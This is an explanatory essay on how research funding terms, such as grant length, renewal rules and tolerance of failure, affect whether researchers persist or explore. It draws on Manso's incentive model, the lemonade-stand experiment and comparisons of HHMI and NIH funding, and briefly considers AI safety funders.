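# How research funding structures encourage persistence or exploration

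## What funding structures are and how they steer research

A funding structure is the set of terms on which someone pays for research: what the money is for, how long it lasts, how to get more of it, and who can end it early. Government agencies, foundations and companies offer very different terms. These terms influence whether a research group stays with its present line of work or tries another, a choice every group faces repeatedly. Most of the evidence comes from biomedicine, where the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the dominant funder, and some comes from business. The same choice now arises in AI safety, a young field that depends largely on philanthropic grants and AI companies' budgets.

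A computer scientist might spend two years on a method for detecting a neural network's mistakes from its internal activity. The method might work on small networks but catch only about half of the mistakes on large ones. Nobody in the group would then know whether the idea is wrong or needs another year.

Two years into a three-year project grant, a researcher has twelve months left and must apply for the next grant well before they run out. Reviewers will compare the results with the plan, so the safe course is to finish the planned experiments, publish the part that works and propose an extension of it, even if the researcher suspects it is a dead end. Two years into a seven-year investigator award, the same researcher would have five years left, which is enough time to rebuild the method for large networks, or to drop it and begin something else without asking anyone.

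Under a programme manager, an official who designs a research programme and can redirect or stop its projects, the researcher no longer makes the final decision. The manager may end the work this month and move the money to a rival team. At an AI company, where the researcher depends on a quarterly share of compute (the processing capacity used to train, run and study AI models), they have to justify the method again every three months, possibly in competition with teams that have a product to ship. Given the same evidence about the method, the researcher will sensibly act differently in these situations.

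### Exploration, exploitation and persistence

The usual terms for this choice come from the organisation theorist James March. His *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991) groups search, risk taking and experimentation under exploration, and refinement, efficiency and execution under exploitation. For research funding, exploration can be defined a little more narrowly as trying an approach whose chance of success is poorly known, partly to find out how likely it is to work, and exploitation as using an approach whose returns are already fairly well known.

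Exploration and exploitation compete for the same money and working hours. An organisation that only explores accumulates half-developed ideas and never becomes good at anything, while one that only exploits may become very good at an inferior technique. March thought organisations were naturally more prone to the second problem, because the rewards of exploration are less certain, arrive later and often go to somebody else. Success with a familiar method also improves a group's skill with it, which makes further success more likely. This can continue until the group no longer has any reason to try a better method, because it has no practice with it.

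March supported the argument with a computer simulation, not data from laboratories. The members of a simulated 50-person organisation ended up knowing more when they adopted its beliefs slowly, because the organisation could learn only from people who still disagreed with it.

Persistence means continuing a line of research after disappointing or ambiguous results, whether or not that is wise. A researcher can persist and explore at once, as the computer scientist does by giving the doubtful method another year, although people sometimes treat the two as opposites. A laboratory that produces reliable papers with a standard technique is exploiting but not persisting, because it has not yet had disappointing results.

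### Two ways to be wrong

A funder or researcher can stop a good line of work too early, or continue a bad one too long. *Scientific Grant Funding* (Azoulay and Li, 2022) describes what looks like the second mistake in Alzheimer's research. For many years NIH money went mainly to the hypothesis that clumps of a protein fragment, beta-amyloid, cause the disease. Work on inflammation, oxidative stress and another protein, tau, got less, while one amyloid drug candidate after another failed. But US regulators have since approved two antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab, that clear amyloid and modestly slow patients' decline, so persisting with the hypothesis may not have been a mistake.

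Examples of stopping too early are harder to find because nobody sees the discovery that an abandoned project would have made. Azoulay and Li describe a related trap in which a field gets no money because it has made little progress, and the lack of money then holds back further progress. As an example of a way out, they give the committee that NIH set up in 1958 to review genetics proposals. Its members also ran symposia and wrote down standards for research methods, and within 20 years grant applications in the field had grown about tenfold. Genetics was already advancing quickly, so the committee was not the only cause of this growth.

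Reducing one of these errors usually increases the other. Suppose a funder supports 100 projects, 40 based on sound ideas and 60 on unsound ones. After two years, 16 of the sound projects look successful, 16 look mixed and 8 look like failures. Of the unsound projects, 6 look successful by luck, 24 look mixed and 30 look like failures. If the funder renews only the projects that look successful, it ends 24 sound projects and keeps 6 unsound ones. If it also renews the mixed cases, it ends only 8 sound projects but keeps 30 unsound ones. Only better evidence, such as a more accurate test at two years, reduces both kinds of error, and early research often has no such test.

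The more a success is worth, the more unsound projects a funder should tolerate. Azoulay and Li imagine funding 200,000 long shots at a cure for cancer, at $1 million each, with an 87 percent chance that at least one succeeds. (That figure requires odds of about one in 100,000 per project. The odds given in their chapter, 0.00001 percent, would yield only a 2 percent chance.) Such a portfolio may be worth funding even though almost every project in it fails.

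### Why carrying on can be rational

A researcher who keeps at a disappointing project is not necessarily committing the sunk-cost fallacy. Textbooks rightly warn against this fallacy, which is letting money already spent affect what to do next even though it cannot be recovered.

One reason is option value, the worth of keeping a choice open while more information arrives. *Investment and Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1992) uses it to explain why firms often absorb operating losses for long periods before they close. Closing is costly to undo, and conditions may improve. *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) had already worked out the price thresholds for entering and leaving a market. A firm should enter only when the price exceeds, by some margin, its running cost plus the interest on the cost of entry. It should leave only when the price is below, by some margin, its running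 cost minus the interest on the cost of exit.

The same reasoning applies to a laboratory that costs $1 million a year to run, $2 million to set up and $400,000 to close, with interest at 5 percent. It is worth opening only if its work is expected to be worth more than $1.1 million a year. Once open, it is worth closing only if that value drops below $980,000. Between these two thresholds, whether to run the laboratory depends on whether it already exists. Dixit found that the gap between the thresholds was substantial even when the sunk costs were small.

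Past effort can matter for other reasons too. *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) argues that people often have good reason to consider what they have spent, because past spending carries information and affects their reputation, and because their money and time are limited. The computer scientist's two years of work show that the method works on small networks, and no untried alternative has even that much evidence behind it. The one remaining year of funding may also be too short to bring an alternative to the same point.

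Persistence is not always justified, however. Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, applied similar mathematics to research with unpredictable outcomes and found that a firm's best policy can be to abandon a project quickly, sometimes while its expected profit is still positive. The evidence on the cost of switching topics is mixed. Azoulay and Li cite work by Myers showing that established scientists seldom change topic for a small grant, or for a small chance of one, which suggests that they find the change expensive. But *Become a better you* (2021) compared scientists' earlier and later papers and found that the further scientists had moved from their original area, the more their citations rose. This correlation does not show that moving caused the rise, because scientists who expect to do well in a new field are the most likely to enter it, and some may have moved to a "hot" field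 where everyone gets more citations.

### The terms that differ

Much research money takes the form of grants, which Azoulay and Li define as upfront payments for results that nobody can fully specify in advance. The funder of a prize pays only for success, and the buyer under a contract states what the researcher must deliver. A grant-maker can do neither, nor can it ask for the money back if the project fails, so it influences research through whom it chooses to fund and the conditions it sets for funding them again. Grants differ mainly in six features: the unit of selection, the duration, the renewal rule, the feedback along the way, the authority to stop, and the number of other funders.

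Funders may select a project, a person or an organisation to support. A project grant funds a specified plan of research for a fixed period. The standard example is the R01, which NIH's *Research Project (R01)* describes as support for a "discrete, specified, circumscribed project". It normally lasts one to five years, and the holder can renew it only by competing again.

An investigator award goes to a researcher, who may freely change the research plan. The best-known version comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a US foundation. HHMI employs its investigators for seven-year terms, which it can renew indefinitely after a successful review. Its president, Erin O'Shea, described the principle as "people, not projects" in the Harvard Gazette's *Seven Harvard affiliates named Howard Hughes Medical Institute investigators* (2021).

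Funders can also back a whole organisation and let it divide the money. The Institute for Progress' *Fund Organizations Not Projects* (2022) supports this approach, arguing that whoever designs the research should control the budget. The US National Science Foundation is trying a similar approach with X-Labs, independent teams that will receive up to $1.5 billion as they reach agreed milestones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* welcomes the scheme but notes that Azoulay doubts whether government money is the right way to expand independent laboratories.

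A research agenda is a connected set of questions and methods that a team pursues over years. *Governing beyond the project* describes projects as temporary units that divide a diffuse agenda into manageable pieces for funders and researchers, each with its own obligations. A team that depends on project grants therefore has to win support for its agenda piece by piece, and a gap between grants can end the agenda. Gläser and Velarde suggest that the more conditions funders attach, the harder researchers may find it to sustain their own programme. *The Drawbacks of Project Funding for Epistemic Innovation* (Franssen, Scholten and colleagues, 2018) notes that science funding has shifted over recent decades from recurrent block funding towards projects, and the concern has grown as a result.

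Complaints about the length of grants are nearly as old as the project grant. The Depression led the Rockefeller Foundation to shift from supporting institutions to making grants of about three years, and in 1937 one of its own officers, Alan Gregg, objected that short grants made "a mockery of long-term planning". The rule for renewing a grant can matter as much as its length. A funder that bases renewal on a count of publications can encourage the wrong kind of persistence. Azoulay and Li warn that scientists may then spend months squeezing a paper out of a weak project when they ought to accept the failure and move on.

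Feedback is what the funder and the researcher learn before the renewal decision, and authority to stop determines who may act on it. Both are often looser in practice than the formal rules suggest. Coburn interviewed 21 biomedical researchers for *Why researchers change direction* and found that they commonly changed direction between receiving a grant and publishing. Whether they could do so depended partly on the type of grant and partly on the funder's attitude. One interviewee compared funders to trains, which reach only the planned destination, and jeeps, which can explore the landscape.

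The fewer funders a researcher can apply to, the more each refusal matters. A researcher with five possible funders can be turned down by one and still find support. When a field has only one funder, that funder's mistakes about what to support affect the whole field.

### Who pays

Government agencies such as NIH mostly work from the bottom up, with scientists proposing projects and panels of other scientists scoring them. Agencies modelled on DARPA, the US defence research agency, work from the top down, with a programme manager picking a problem and then looking for teams to work on it. Azoulay and Li think this suits a funder that knows what it wants, as a defence ministry buying technology for its own use often does. Foundations don't answer to voters or customers and can set almost any terms they like.

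Companies pay their own staff, and managers set priorities. Azoulay and Li know of no evidence on whether outside grants or internal hierarchies lead to better choices of research. They were discussing public institutes with their own laboratories, but the same considerations apply to companies. A manager may know things about a project that no outside reviewer could, but is also exposed to lobbying from colleagues.

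AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, whether through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Part of it is alignment, the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. An alignment agenda is a research agenda directed at that problem, such as interpretability, which tries to work out from a model's internal calculations why it produces the outputs it does. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of who gives money in the field, names the foundation Coefficient Giving as by far the largest funder. Smaller foundations and pooled donor funds come next. Governments contribute through programmes such as the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft also back, and AI Forge, which DARPA and the National Science Foundation run. AI companies also do a great deal of safety research with their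 own staff and compute.

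## The theory of funding exploration

Economists usually treat pay as a way to stop people from shirking. On this view, an employer who cannot watch people work should pay them for results and dismiss those who fail. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) shows that this works badly when the employer wants people to try something new. The paper is mainly about executives, though it also mentions university tenure, and its argument applies equally well to funders and researchers.

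### Two methods, two periods

In the model, a researcher works for two periods, each of which ends in success or failure. In each period the researcher can use a known method, try a new one with an unknown chance of success, or do no real work. The new method is initially less likely to succeed than the known one, but a success makes it look better. The sensible way to explore is therefore to try the new method in the first period, keep it if it works, and return to the known method if it doesn't.

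Suppose the known method succeeds half the time. The new method has a 30 percent chance of being good, in which case it succeeds 90 percent of the time. Otherwise it succeeds 10 percent of the time. Its first trial therefore succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. After one success, the chance of another rises to 74 percent. After a failure, the chance of success drops to 14 percent, and the researcher should go back to the known method.

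A researcher who starts with the new method can expect 0.34 successes in the first period and 0.34 × 0.735 + 0.66 × 0.5 = 0.58 in the second, for a total of 0.92, compared with 1.00 from the known method. Starting with the new method is slightly better over three periods (1.514 against 1.500) and better by a wider margin over five (2.71 against 2.50). Trying the new method lowers expected successes by 0.16 only in the first period, but if the method is good, the researcher benefits in every remaining period.

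Manso gives the general condition for two periods. If the known method succeeds with probability p, and the new method succeeds again with probability q after a first success, exploring is worthwhile when the new method's initial chance of success is at least p / (1 + q − p). In the example, this threshold is about 40 percent, and the new method's chance is only 34 percent. The threshold is lower when there are more periods or when colleagues can use what the researcher discovers.

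If a funder pays for the first of three periods and renews for the other two only after a success, the chance of renewal is 50 percent with the known method and 34 percent with the new one. Expected successes are now 1.00 for the known method and 0.85 for the new one. A researcher who previously had a slight reason to explore now has a strong reason not to, whether they care about discoveries or about keeping their job. If the funder instead waited until the end of the second period and renewed anyone with at least one success by then, the chances of renewal would be closer, at 75 percent with the known method and 67 percent with the new one.

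The rule would favour the known method even if researchers ignored it. Of 100 laboratories using each method, about 50 using the known method and 34 using the other would survive the first renewal. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) simulates selection among laboratories over 1,000 rounds. Selection favoured risk-taking laboratories more often when the payoff to a risky success was larger.

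### What the funder should pay for

In Manso's model, the funder sees results, but not whether the researcher worked or which method they used. It has to tie payments to results so that exploring is the researcher's best choice, at the lowest possible cost. It cannot fine the researcher.

To put numbers on this, let a period with the known method cost the researcher 1 unit of effort and a period with the new method 1.5. Let a researcher who does no real work still have a lucky success a quarter of the time. Manso's formulas then give these total payments, in the same units:

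| Results in the two periods | Cheapest pay that induces the known method | Cheapest pay that induces exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 8.0 | 16.4 |
| Success, failure | 4.0 | 0 |
| Failure, success | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Failure, failure | 0 | 2.2 |

The middle column shows ordinary pay for results, at 4 units per success. The right-hand column looks perverse because a researcher who fails twice earns more than one who succeeds and then fails.

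The funder pays nothing for an early success alone because the known method produces early successes more often, so rewarding them would push the researcher towards it. Waiting also lets the funder learn more about what the researcher did in the first period. The large payment for two successes gives the researcher a reason to work, but in this example the funder cannot use it to distinguish researchers who explore from those who don't, because two successes in a row have a 25 percent chance with either method. An early failure is stronger evidence of exploration, because its probability is 66 percent with the new method and 50 percent with the known one.

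Manso calls exploration "radical" when an early failure is stronger evidence that the researcher explored than two successes would be. The funder may have to pay for failure itself only in this case. If the exploration is more moderate, or takes little extra effort, it is enough to pay nothing for early success and a lot for late success.

The funder expects to pay 6.9 units for exploration, compared with 4.0 for the known method. Manso worked out the cheapest way to get exploration, but this doesn't establish that exploration is worth paying for. With the numbers used for the paper's charts, exploration yields 0.86 expected successes, compared with 1.00 for the known method, so a funder would want it only if the knowledge gained had some value beyond the two periods.

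The researcher also needs to learn the first result before choosing the second method, because exploring means going back to the old method if the new one fails. A researcher who starts with the new method can expect 0.92 successes with this feedback, but at most 0.84 without it.

The funder also cannot settle the payments one period at a time, because paying for a first-period success favours the known method and paying for a first-period failure favours doing nothing. In the example, one-period contracts could produce exploration only if the new method took less than about half as much effort as the known one. The funder has to promise the later reward in advance, and the researcher has to believe it will be paid.

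The promise not to terminate is the hardest to keep. After a failure, a researcher who stays on can expect to earn 2 units in the second period for 1 unit of effort. If failure means dismissal, that surplus of 1 unit disappears, and an explorer is more likely to lose it than someone using the known method. To keep exploration attractive, the funder would have to raise the payment for an early failure from 2.2 units to 3.2. The promise not to terminate therefore saves the funder a full unit, and it was right to make that promise even if, once a failure has happened, it would gain half a unit by stopping. Manso calls continuing when stopping looks efficient "excessive continuation". If the main danger is instead that researchers will do nothing, the threat of dismissal helps, and the funder should dismiss even some people it would later prefer to keep.

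Tenure is one way to make such a promise. Manso also describes an arrangement at Bank of America, which tested new services in 25 branches and gave the team running the tests a target failure rate of 30 percent. In the first year, only 10 percent of the experiments failed. The team's leader explained that the rest of the bank would not accept the team if it failed too often, and executives considered raising the target to 40 percent. An official promise to tolerate failure does little if people think their colleagues will hold failures against them.

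Research funders rarely write contracts as elaborate as Manso's. *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (2026) notes that researchers' reports typically influence whether a project continues, while the amount of funding depends on how long ago the funder approved it. Funders therefore have to motivate researchers through renewal instead of bonuses, mainly by setting the length of the grant and the leniency of the early reviews. They have one advantage over the employer in Manso's model, because a grant proposal normally names its method. The more clearly a funder can observe the researcher's choice of method, the more it can pay for that choice directly instead of inferring it from results.

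The best contract for exploratory work does not always delay reward. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) models a researcher who decides how many approaches to open. In this model, the best contract under time pressure gives the researcher the largest share of an early success, and the share falls steadily the later success comes.

### The lemonade stand experiment

*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) reports a laboratory test of the theory at Harvard Business School. Each subject ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing its location, recipe, colour and price. In a letter, the previous manager described a decent strategy for the business district and admitted to never having tried anywhere else. The best location was the school, but moving there paid off only after large changes to at least two of the other settings.

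The groups differed only in how Ederer and Manso paid them. The amounts are in francs, the experiment's own currency.

| Pay | Subjects | Share at the best location in the final period |
|---|---|---|
| 50 francs per period | 51 | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 40% |
| Half of the profits from the last 10 periods | 47 | 80% |
| The same, but the game ends after period 10 if profits so far are below 800 francs | 71 | 45% |
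| The same, with 250 francs for anyone whose game ends early | 78 | 65% |

Subjects who earned half of all profits mostly adjusted the old manager's recipe. In the first 10 periods they chose a different location only 51 percent of the time, against 82 percent for subjects on the delayed scheme, whose early profits did not count. Subjects on a fixed wage had nothing to lose by exploring, but they explored less carefully. Among them, 55 percent kept good records of what they had tried, against 82 percent of those on the delayed scheme. The delayed scheme therefore worked both because it tolerated early failure and because the later reward gave people a reason to explore systematically.

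The evidence on termination is a little weaker than it looks in the table, because the last two rows leave out subjects whose games ended early (18 and 27 percent of their groups). When Ederer and Manso included every subject's location at the end of period 10, the threat of termination was still clearly harmful, but the benefit of the 250-franc payment was no longer statistically significant.

They also checked whether the pay scheme had worked as a hint, since someone who hears that early profits don't count may guess that exploring is wise. They showed another 70 subjects both profit-sharing schemes and rolled a die to decide which one applied. Of those paid only from later profits, 69 percent ended at the best location, compared with 39 percent of the others.

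A second experiment, with 30 subjects, copied Manso's model directly. Subjects could prospect for gold on a familiar mountain, try an unfamiliar one or stay at home. When the unfamiliar mountain had a 35 percent chance of being rich, 24 of the 30 tried it first under delayed pay, compared with 9 under ordinary profit sharing. When the chance was 5 percent, the employer's expected profit was lower under delayed pay (59) than under profit sharing (76), because 17 of the 30 subjects stayed at home in the first period. A contract that tolerates early failure therefore benefits the employer only if the new approach has a reasonable chance of working.

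The experimenters designed the lemonade game so that a better strategy existed away from the starting point, but researchers have no guarantee that a better approach exists. The game also differed from a research career in that it lasted an hour and paid about $24. A team led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University has registered a *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, which the registry lists as ongoing. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) compared HHMI investigators with NIH grantees and found a similar pattern outside the laboratory.

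### What tolerance costs the funder

In *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) accept that tolerance of failure makes people more willing to explore, but argue that it makes funders less willing to pay for exploration. A funder who has promised to continue cannot save money by stopping after bad news, and so avoids projects in which an early test is likely to bring very bad news.

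Suppose a project begins with a test that costs $1 million, followed by a second stage that costs $4 million. The test has a 20 percent chance of success. If it succeeds, the project will be worth $20 million once the second stage is complete. If it fails, the project is worth nothing. An investor who can stop after the test pays for the second stage only if the test succeeds, so the expected gain is 0.2 × (20 − 4) − 1 = $2.2 million. An investor who must commit to both stages has an expected loss of $1 million (0.2 × 20 − 5 = −1) and will not start.

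Some projects, however, can be funded only by a committed investor. Suppose instead that the project is worth $14 million after a success and $3 million after a failure. The committed investor can now expect to gain $0.2 million, and the investor who is free to stop can expect to gain $1 million. But if the founder would dislike a cancellation as much as losing $1.5 million, the founder and the investor who is free to stop would together expect to lose from a deal, so only the committed investor can fund the project. The first project would still go ahead with an investor who was free to stop, even if the founder disliked cancellation just as much.

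Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf define a project as more experimental if its first stage reveals more, for a given expected payoff. A very risky project is not necessarily experimental, since it may reveal nothing until the end. The more experimental a project is, the more likely it is that only an investor who is free to stop will fund it. But most founders prefer a tolerant investor, and investors compete for founders, so all investors may end up promising tolerance, leaving nobody to fund the most experimental work.

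Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf see the same trade-off in doctoral programmes. Chicago has a reputation for cutting many students after their general exams, so it can take a chance on unconventional applicants. MIT, which graduates most of the students it admits, has more reason to choose applicants who are strong by conventional measures.

Most research funders don't need a profit, and Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf think universities and governments can be more tolerant of failure than investors can. But their budgets are still limited. With $100 million, a funder committed to paying for both stages could start 20 projects like the first one above, and about 4 would pass the test. A funder that was free to stop after the first stage would spend an average of $1.8 million per project, so it could start about 55, and about 11 would pass. This assumes that equally good researchers would apply on the harsher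 terms and still propose equally bold work, which Manso's model gives reason to doubt. A funder that has promised nothing can also end up committed if it can't credibly refuse more money to a project it has already paid for (a soft budget constraint).

Studies of funded projects can miss the ideas that failure-tolerant investors decline to fund. Tian and Wang (2014), in *Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation*, found that companies with more failure-tolerant venture capital investors were more innovative, but their sample consisted of companies that had gone public, so it could not include those ideas.

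### When nobody can see effort

Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, offer a reason why scientists might choose rules for themselves that encourage caution. In their model, the scientific community decides how to reward discoveries. It can see what researchers publish, but not how hard they worked or how much risk they took, so it can't tell whether a project failed because it was risky or because the researcher did little work. The community must therefore reward publications more than failures to give researchers a reason to work hard, but this also encourages them to choose projects that are sure to produce a publication.

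The community could offset this by rewarding major discoveries very generously. But researchers dislike risking their livelihoods, so they prefer flatter rewards and accept slower progress. In Gross and Bergstrom's numerical example, riskier projects are less likely to produce a publication, but their publications are worth more on average. Scientific output is highest when a hard-working researcher's project has a 50% chance of failing. A planner who cared mainly about progress could get an average output of 0.25 per researcher. The reward rules that researchers prefer yield 0.203, about a fifth less, but leave researchers better off.

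Researchers avoid risk because the community cannot see their effort. If it could, it could pay everyone who worked hard the same amount regardless of results, and researchers would have no reason to avoid risk, even if the risk itself stayed hidden. This suggests that a manager who visits the laboratory every month can forgive more failures than a distant panel that reads only publication lists.

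Many funders invite risky proposals and also ask applicants what their last grant produced. Gross and Bergstrom acknowledge that this sends a mixed message, but think it may be a reasonable compromise for a community that can verify only outputs.

Their conclusion is gloomier than Manso's partly because of their assumptions. Each researcher in their model does a single project, so the community never sees a second one from the same person. They also rule out paying more for a failure than for a publication, which Manso's funder sometimes has to do. Their proof that researchers take too little risk covers only the case in which effort affects the chance of publishing but not the value of the publication. For the more realistic case, in which effort affects both, they give a numerical example and argue that the same logic should hold.

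These models also treat all researchers as equally able. In practice, a funder can follow a researcher over many projects, which makes it easier to tell bad luck from idleness, but a run of failures may then count as evidence that the researcher is not very able. In *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation*, Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016) studied long-term contracts in which the researcher's ability and effort are both hidden and the quality of the project is uncertain. They found that, in general, only the combination of all three conditions rules out an efficient contract.

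## Long-term investigator awards compared with project grants

In the 1990s, leading biomedical scientists in the United States worked under two kinds of funding that resembled the contracts in Manso's model. NIH's project grants paid for steady results, while HHMI's investigator awards tolerated early failure and rewarded later success. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay et al., 2011) compared scientists who held each kind. The science blog Nintil notes that many people treat the paper's result as a vindication of funding people instead of projects.

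### The two schemes in the 1990s

| | HHMI investigator award | NIH R01 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The scientist's research, whatever direction it took | A project with specified aims |
| Length of a term | Five years | Three to five years |
| Evidence needed to win it | A strong record, including a major paper without the scientist's former mentor | A detailed plan and preliminary data |
| First renewal review | Lenient | As strict as any other |
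| Basis for renewal | A packet of five papers | A new application in open competition |
| After a refusal | Two years of reduced support (the phase-down) | Funding stopped |

R01 applicants needed preliminary data, early results that make a plan look feasible, so they had to do part of the risky work before NIH would pay for it.

The terms were similar in length, so the two kinds of funding differed mainly in what happened when a term ended. HHMI investigators believed that reviewers at the first renewal mainly wanted to see new projects with uncertain payoffs. Azoulay and colleagues checked this belief against HHMI's decisions and found that a scientist's performance affected the second review much more than the first. Investigators who failed a review also had two years to find other funding. Azoulay told MIT News that "the researcher has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished."

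### How the comparison worked

Azoulay's team compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They chose prize winners because HHMI investigators would have outperformed average R01 holders whatever the terms of their funding. By Nintil's calculation, the HHMI investigators still had stronger records before appointment, with an average of 31 percent more papers than the prize winners and 2.3 times as many papers in the top 1 percent by citations.

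The team used two methods to make the comparison fairer. One was propensity-score weighting, which first estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from their high-impact papers as last author (in biology, usually the head of the laboratory), NIH funding, gender, degree, career age and type of laboratory. A prize winner with an estimated 50 percent chance then counted for more than one with a 5 percent chance. After weighting, the prize winners resembled the scientists HHMI had chosen more closely, at least on these measures.

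Difference-in-differences compares changes instead of levels. Suppose an HHMI investigator goes from 6 papers a year to 9 after appointment, while a similar prize winner goes from 5 to 6. The investigator gained three papers and the prize winner gained one, so the estimated effect of the award is two papers a year. The investigator's initial lead of one paper does not affect the estimate. This assumes that without the award the investigator would also have gained only one paper. The study's main estimates combine both methods.

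### More hits and more flops

By those estimates, an HHMI appointment led to 39 percent more papers, and 96 percent more papers in the top 1 percent by citations. HHMI investigators also beat their own earlier citation records more often than the prize winners did. But they published 35 percent more flops, meaning papers cited less than the scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment, adjusted for year of publication.

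Azoulay and colleagues see the flops as important evidence that the award changed how people worked. If HHMI had only picked more talented scientists, those scientists should have had more hits and fewer flops, whereas scientists who take bigger risks should have more of both.

This argument is weaker than it sounds, because flops rose no faster than total output. Under the three estimates, a scientist who would otherwise have published 100 papers, including 5 hits and 10 flops, would instead publish 139, including about 10 hits and 13 or 14 flops. Flops would still make up about 10 percent of the total, and a bigger laboratory that published more of everything would show the same increase in flops. The increase in hits is more striking, because their share rises from 5 percent to 7. Greater talent alone would probably have reduced the share of flops, so the figures suggest some extra risk-taking,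 though less than "more hits and more flops" implies. They also exclude experiments that failed so completely that nobody published them.

After appointment, HHMI investigators also changed the subject matter of their papers more than the prize winners did, as measured by keywords, and a wider range of journals cited their work. In the unadjusted data, the overlap between earlier and later keywords was 18 percent lower for the HHMI group. The evidence that their topics were newer is weak. Nintil puts the difference at 0.027 years, or about ten days, and it was not statistically significant in the simpler difference-in-differences estimate.

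The main result also depends on the method. The gain in top papers is 43 percent under the simpler estimate, less than half the headline figure. According to Nintil, Azoulay's team acknowledged that the higher estimate was more likely to be distorted by trends that began before the appointment.

### Did HHMI change its scientists or choose well?

HHMI's judges could assess candidates on qualities that don't appear in publication and grant records. The weighting can correct only for what is in those records, and Nintil points out that the model explained just 16 percent of the variation in who got an appointment.

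If the judges could recognise promise that the model did not account for, the award could have looked effective even if it did nothing. Suppose 100 scientists have each produced four top papers in five years. Fifty are able enough to repeat this, while the other fifty were lucky and will fall back to two. The judges appoint 20 of the able ones. Over the next five years, the appointees will average four top papers and the other 80 scientists will average 2.75 ((30 × 4 + 50 × 2) / 80), so the award will appear to raise output by 45 percent even though it had no effect. Nintil found a hint of this in the study, where the prize winners' output of top papers declined and nobody explained why.

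Azoulay and colleagues had anticipated much of this criticism. They interviewed senior HHMI administrators about what the judges valued, mainly independence from former mentors and the ability to run a laboratory, and built measures of both into the model. They also showed that the two groups had been about equally exploratory beforehand, judging by the newness of their topics and the range of journals that cited them. The prize panels and HHMI's panels often shared members, who were unlikely to be better at spotting exploratory scientists for HHMI than for the prizes. Adventurous scientists also couldn't put themselves forward, because universities made the nominations and were allowed only a few. Nintil replies that universities knew what HHMI liked and could nominate accordingly.

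The best of these answers is that the groups had similar habits before the award, but those habits reflect exploration, not ability. Azoulay's team conceded that the judges may have been good at identifying scientists who would have pushed the frontier anyway. The award therefore plausibly had a real effect, but the 96 percent figure is probably too high.

### What came with the award

Even if the award caused the whole difference, this study can't show which part of the award mattered. HHMI investigators received longer funding and a more lenient first review, but they also received money, a salary, high-quality feedback and the prestige of the HHMI name, and they had to spend at least 75 percent of their time on research. The next section covers studies that isolate the length of funding.

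Money is an obvious alternative explanation. HHMI investigators could also hold R01s, and many did. They began with 35 percent more NIH funding than the prize winners and ended with 18 percent less, so HHMI money replaced some of their NIH funding, but they still had a good deal of both. In effect, the study compared scientists who had project grants and an investigator award with scientists who had only project grants. Those with both could disappoint one funder and still have support from the other.

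HHMI laboratories trained nearly five times as many future winners of early-career prizes as the comparison group. Azoulay and colleagues thought it likely that talented students and postdocs with a taste for exploration had sought these laboratories out. Some of the benefit may then have come from drawing trainees away from other laboratories. If so, the gain to science as a whole was smaller than the gap between the two groups, and a much larger programme could not reproduce that gap, because the supply of such trainees is limited.

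Azoulay himself has said that it is unclear how well the model would scale. Nintil thinks more scientists could benefit than the few hundred who hold such awards, but considers the evidence too weak to settle the matter. It also disputes the study's description of the typical R01 as a three-year grant, a figure that came from pooling grants made between 1960 and 2002. Three-year R01s were already uncommon by 2011, so the contrast between the long-term awards and a modern R01 would be smaller.

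### NIH's own investigator awards

NIH began its Director's Pioneer Award in 2004. NIH said biomedical researchers had complained that the R01 grant's requirements for detailed plans and preliminary data limited risk-taking. The Pioneer Award provides up to five years of funding based on a researcher's record and a broad outline of their ideas.

An evaluation that Nintil summarises covered the 35 Pioneers of 2004 to 2006. The evaluators compared them with similar R01 holders, randomly chosen R01 holders, HHMI investigators and finalists who had missed the award, and had 94 experts rate the impact and innovation of 1,923 papers. Pioneers and HHMI investigators ranked highest, followed by the finalists, the similar R01 holders and the random group. A Pioneer in the bottom quarter of the Pioneers' ratings did about as well as an R01 holder in the top quarter of the similar group.

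The finalists should be the fairest comparison because they nearly won. Excluding one exceptional paper, their publications resembled those of the matched R01 holders and fell short of the Pioneers'. But the finalists also had slightly fewer citations than the Pioneers before the competition, so the gap may reflect the panel's choice of stronger applicants.

The Pioneer evaluation also found that the average R01 cost almost half as much as a Pioneer award, and that the same money spent on randomly chosen R01s would have produced about twice as many papers and usually more citations in total. The Pioneers' most-cited papers did better than those of the random R01 holders, but the evaluation did not compare how many of these exceptional papers each scheme produced per dollar. Its results therefore favour R01s for a funder that wants the largest volume of useful work. They give some reason to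 prefer Pioneer awards when the main aim is rare breakthroughs, but do not show that the awards are worth the extra cost.

Pioneers did use their freedom. In an earlier evaluation, 7 of 21 had changed their plans and 6 thought their project had failed. Yet about 80 percent of rejected applicants pursued their ideas at least in part, with other grants or no funding, and 24 percent pursued them completely. So the award was often not the only way to try an unusual idea.

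The National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), one of NIH's institutes, has been running a larger experiment. Its Maximizing Investigators' Research Award, or MIRA, supports a laboratory's whole programme for five years, and in return the scientist gives up other NIGMS grants. *Mixed feelings about MIRA*, published by Genes to Genomes, explained that NIGMS promised to generally adjust budgets up or down at renewal rather than cut them off. It has largely kept this promise. When the earliest awards came up for renewal in 2021, the success rate was 86 percent, against 45.3 percent for R01s, according to FASEB, a federation of biological research societies. Among scientists who had started on the award early in their careers, it was 72 percent, against 33 percent for their R01 counterparts.

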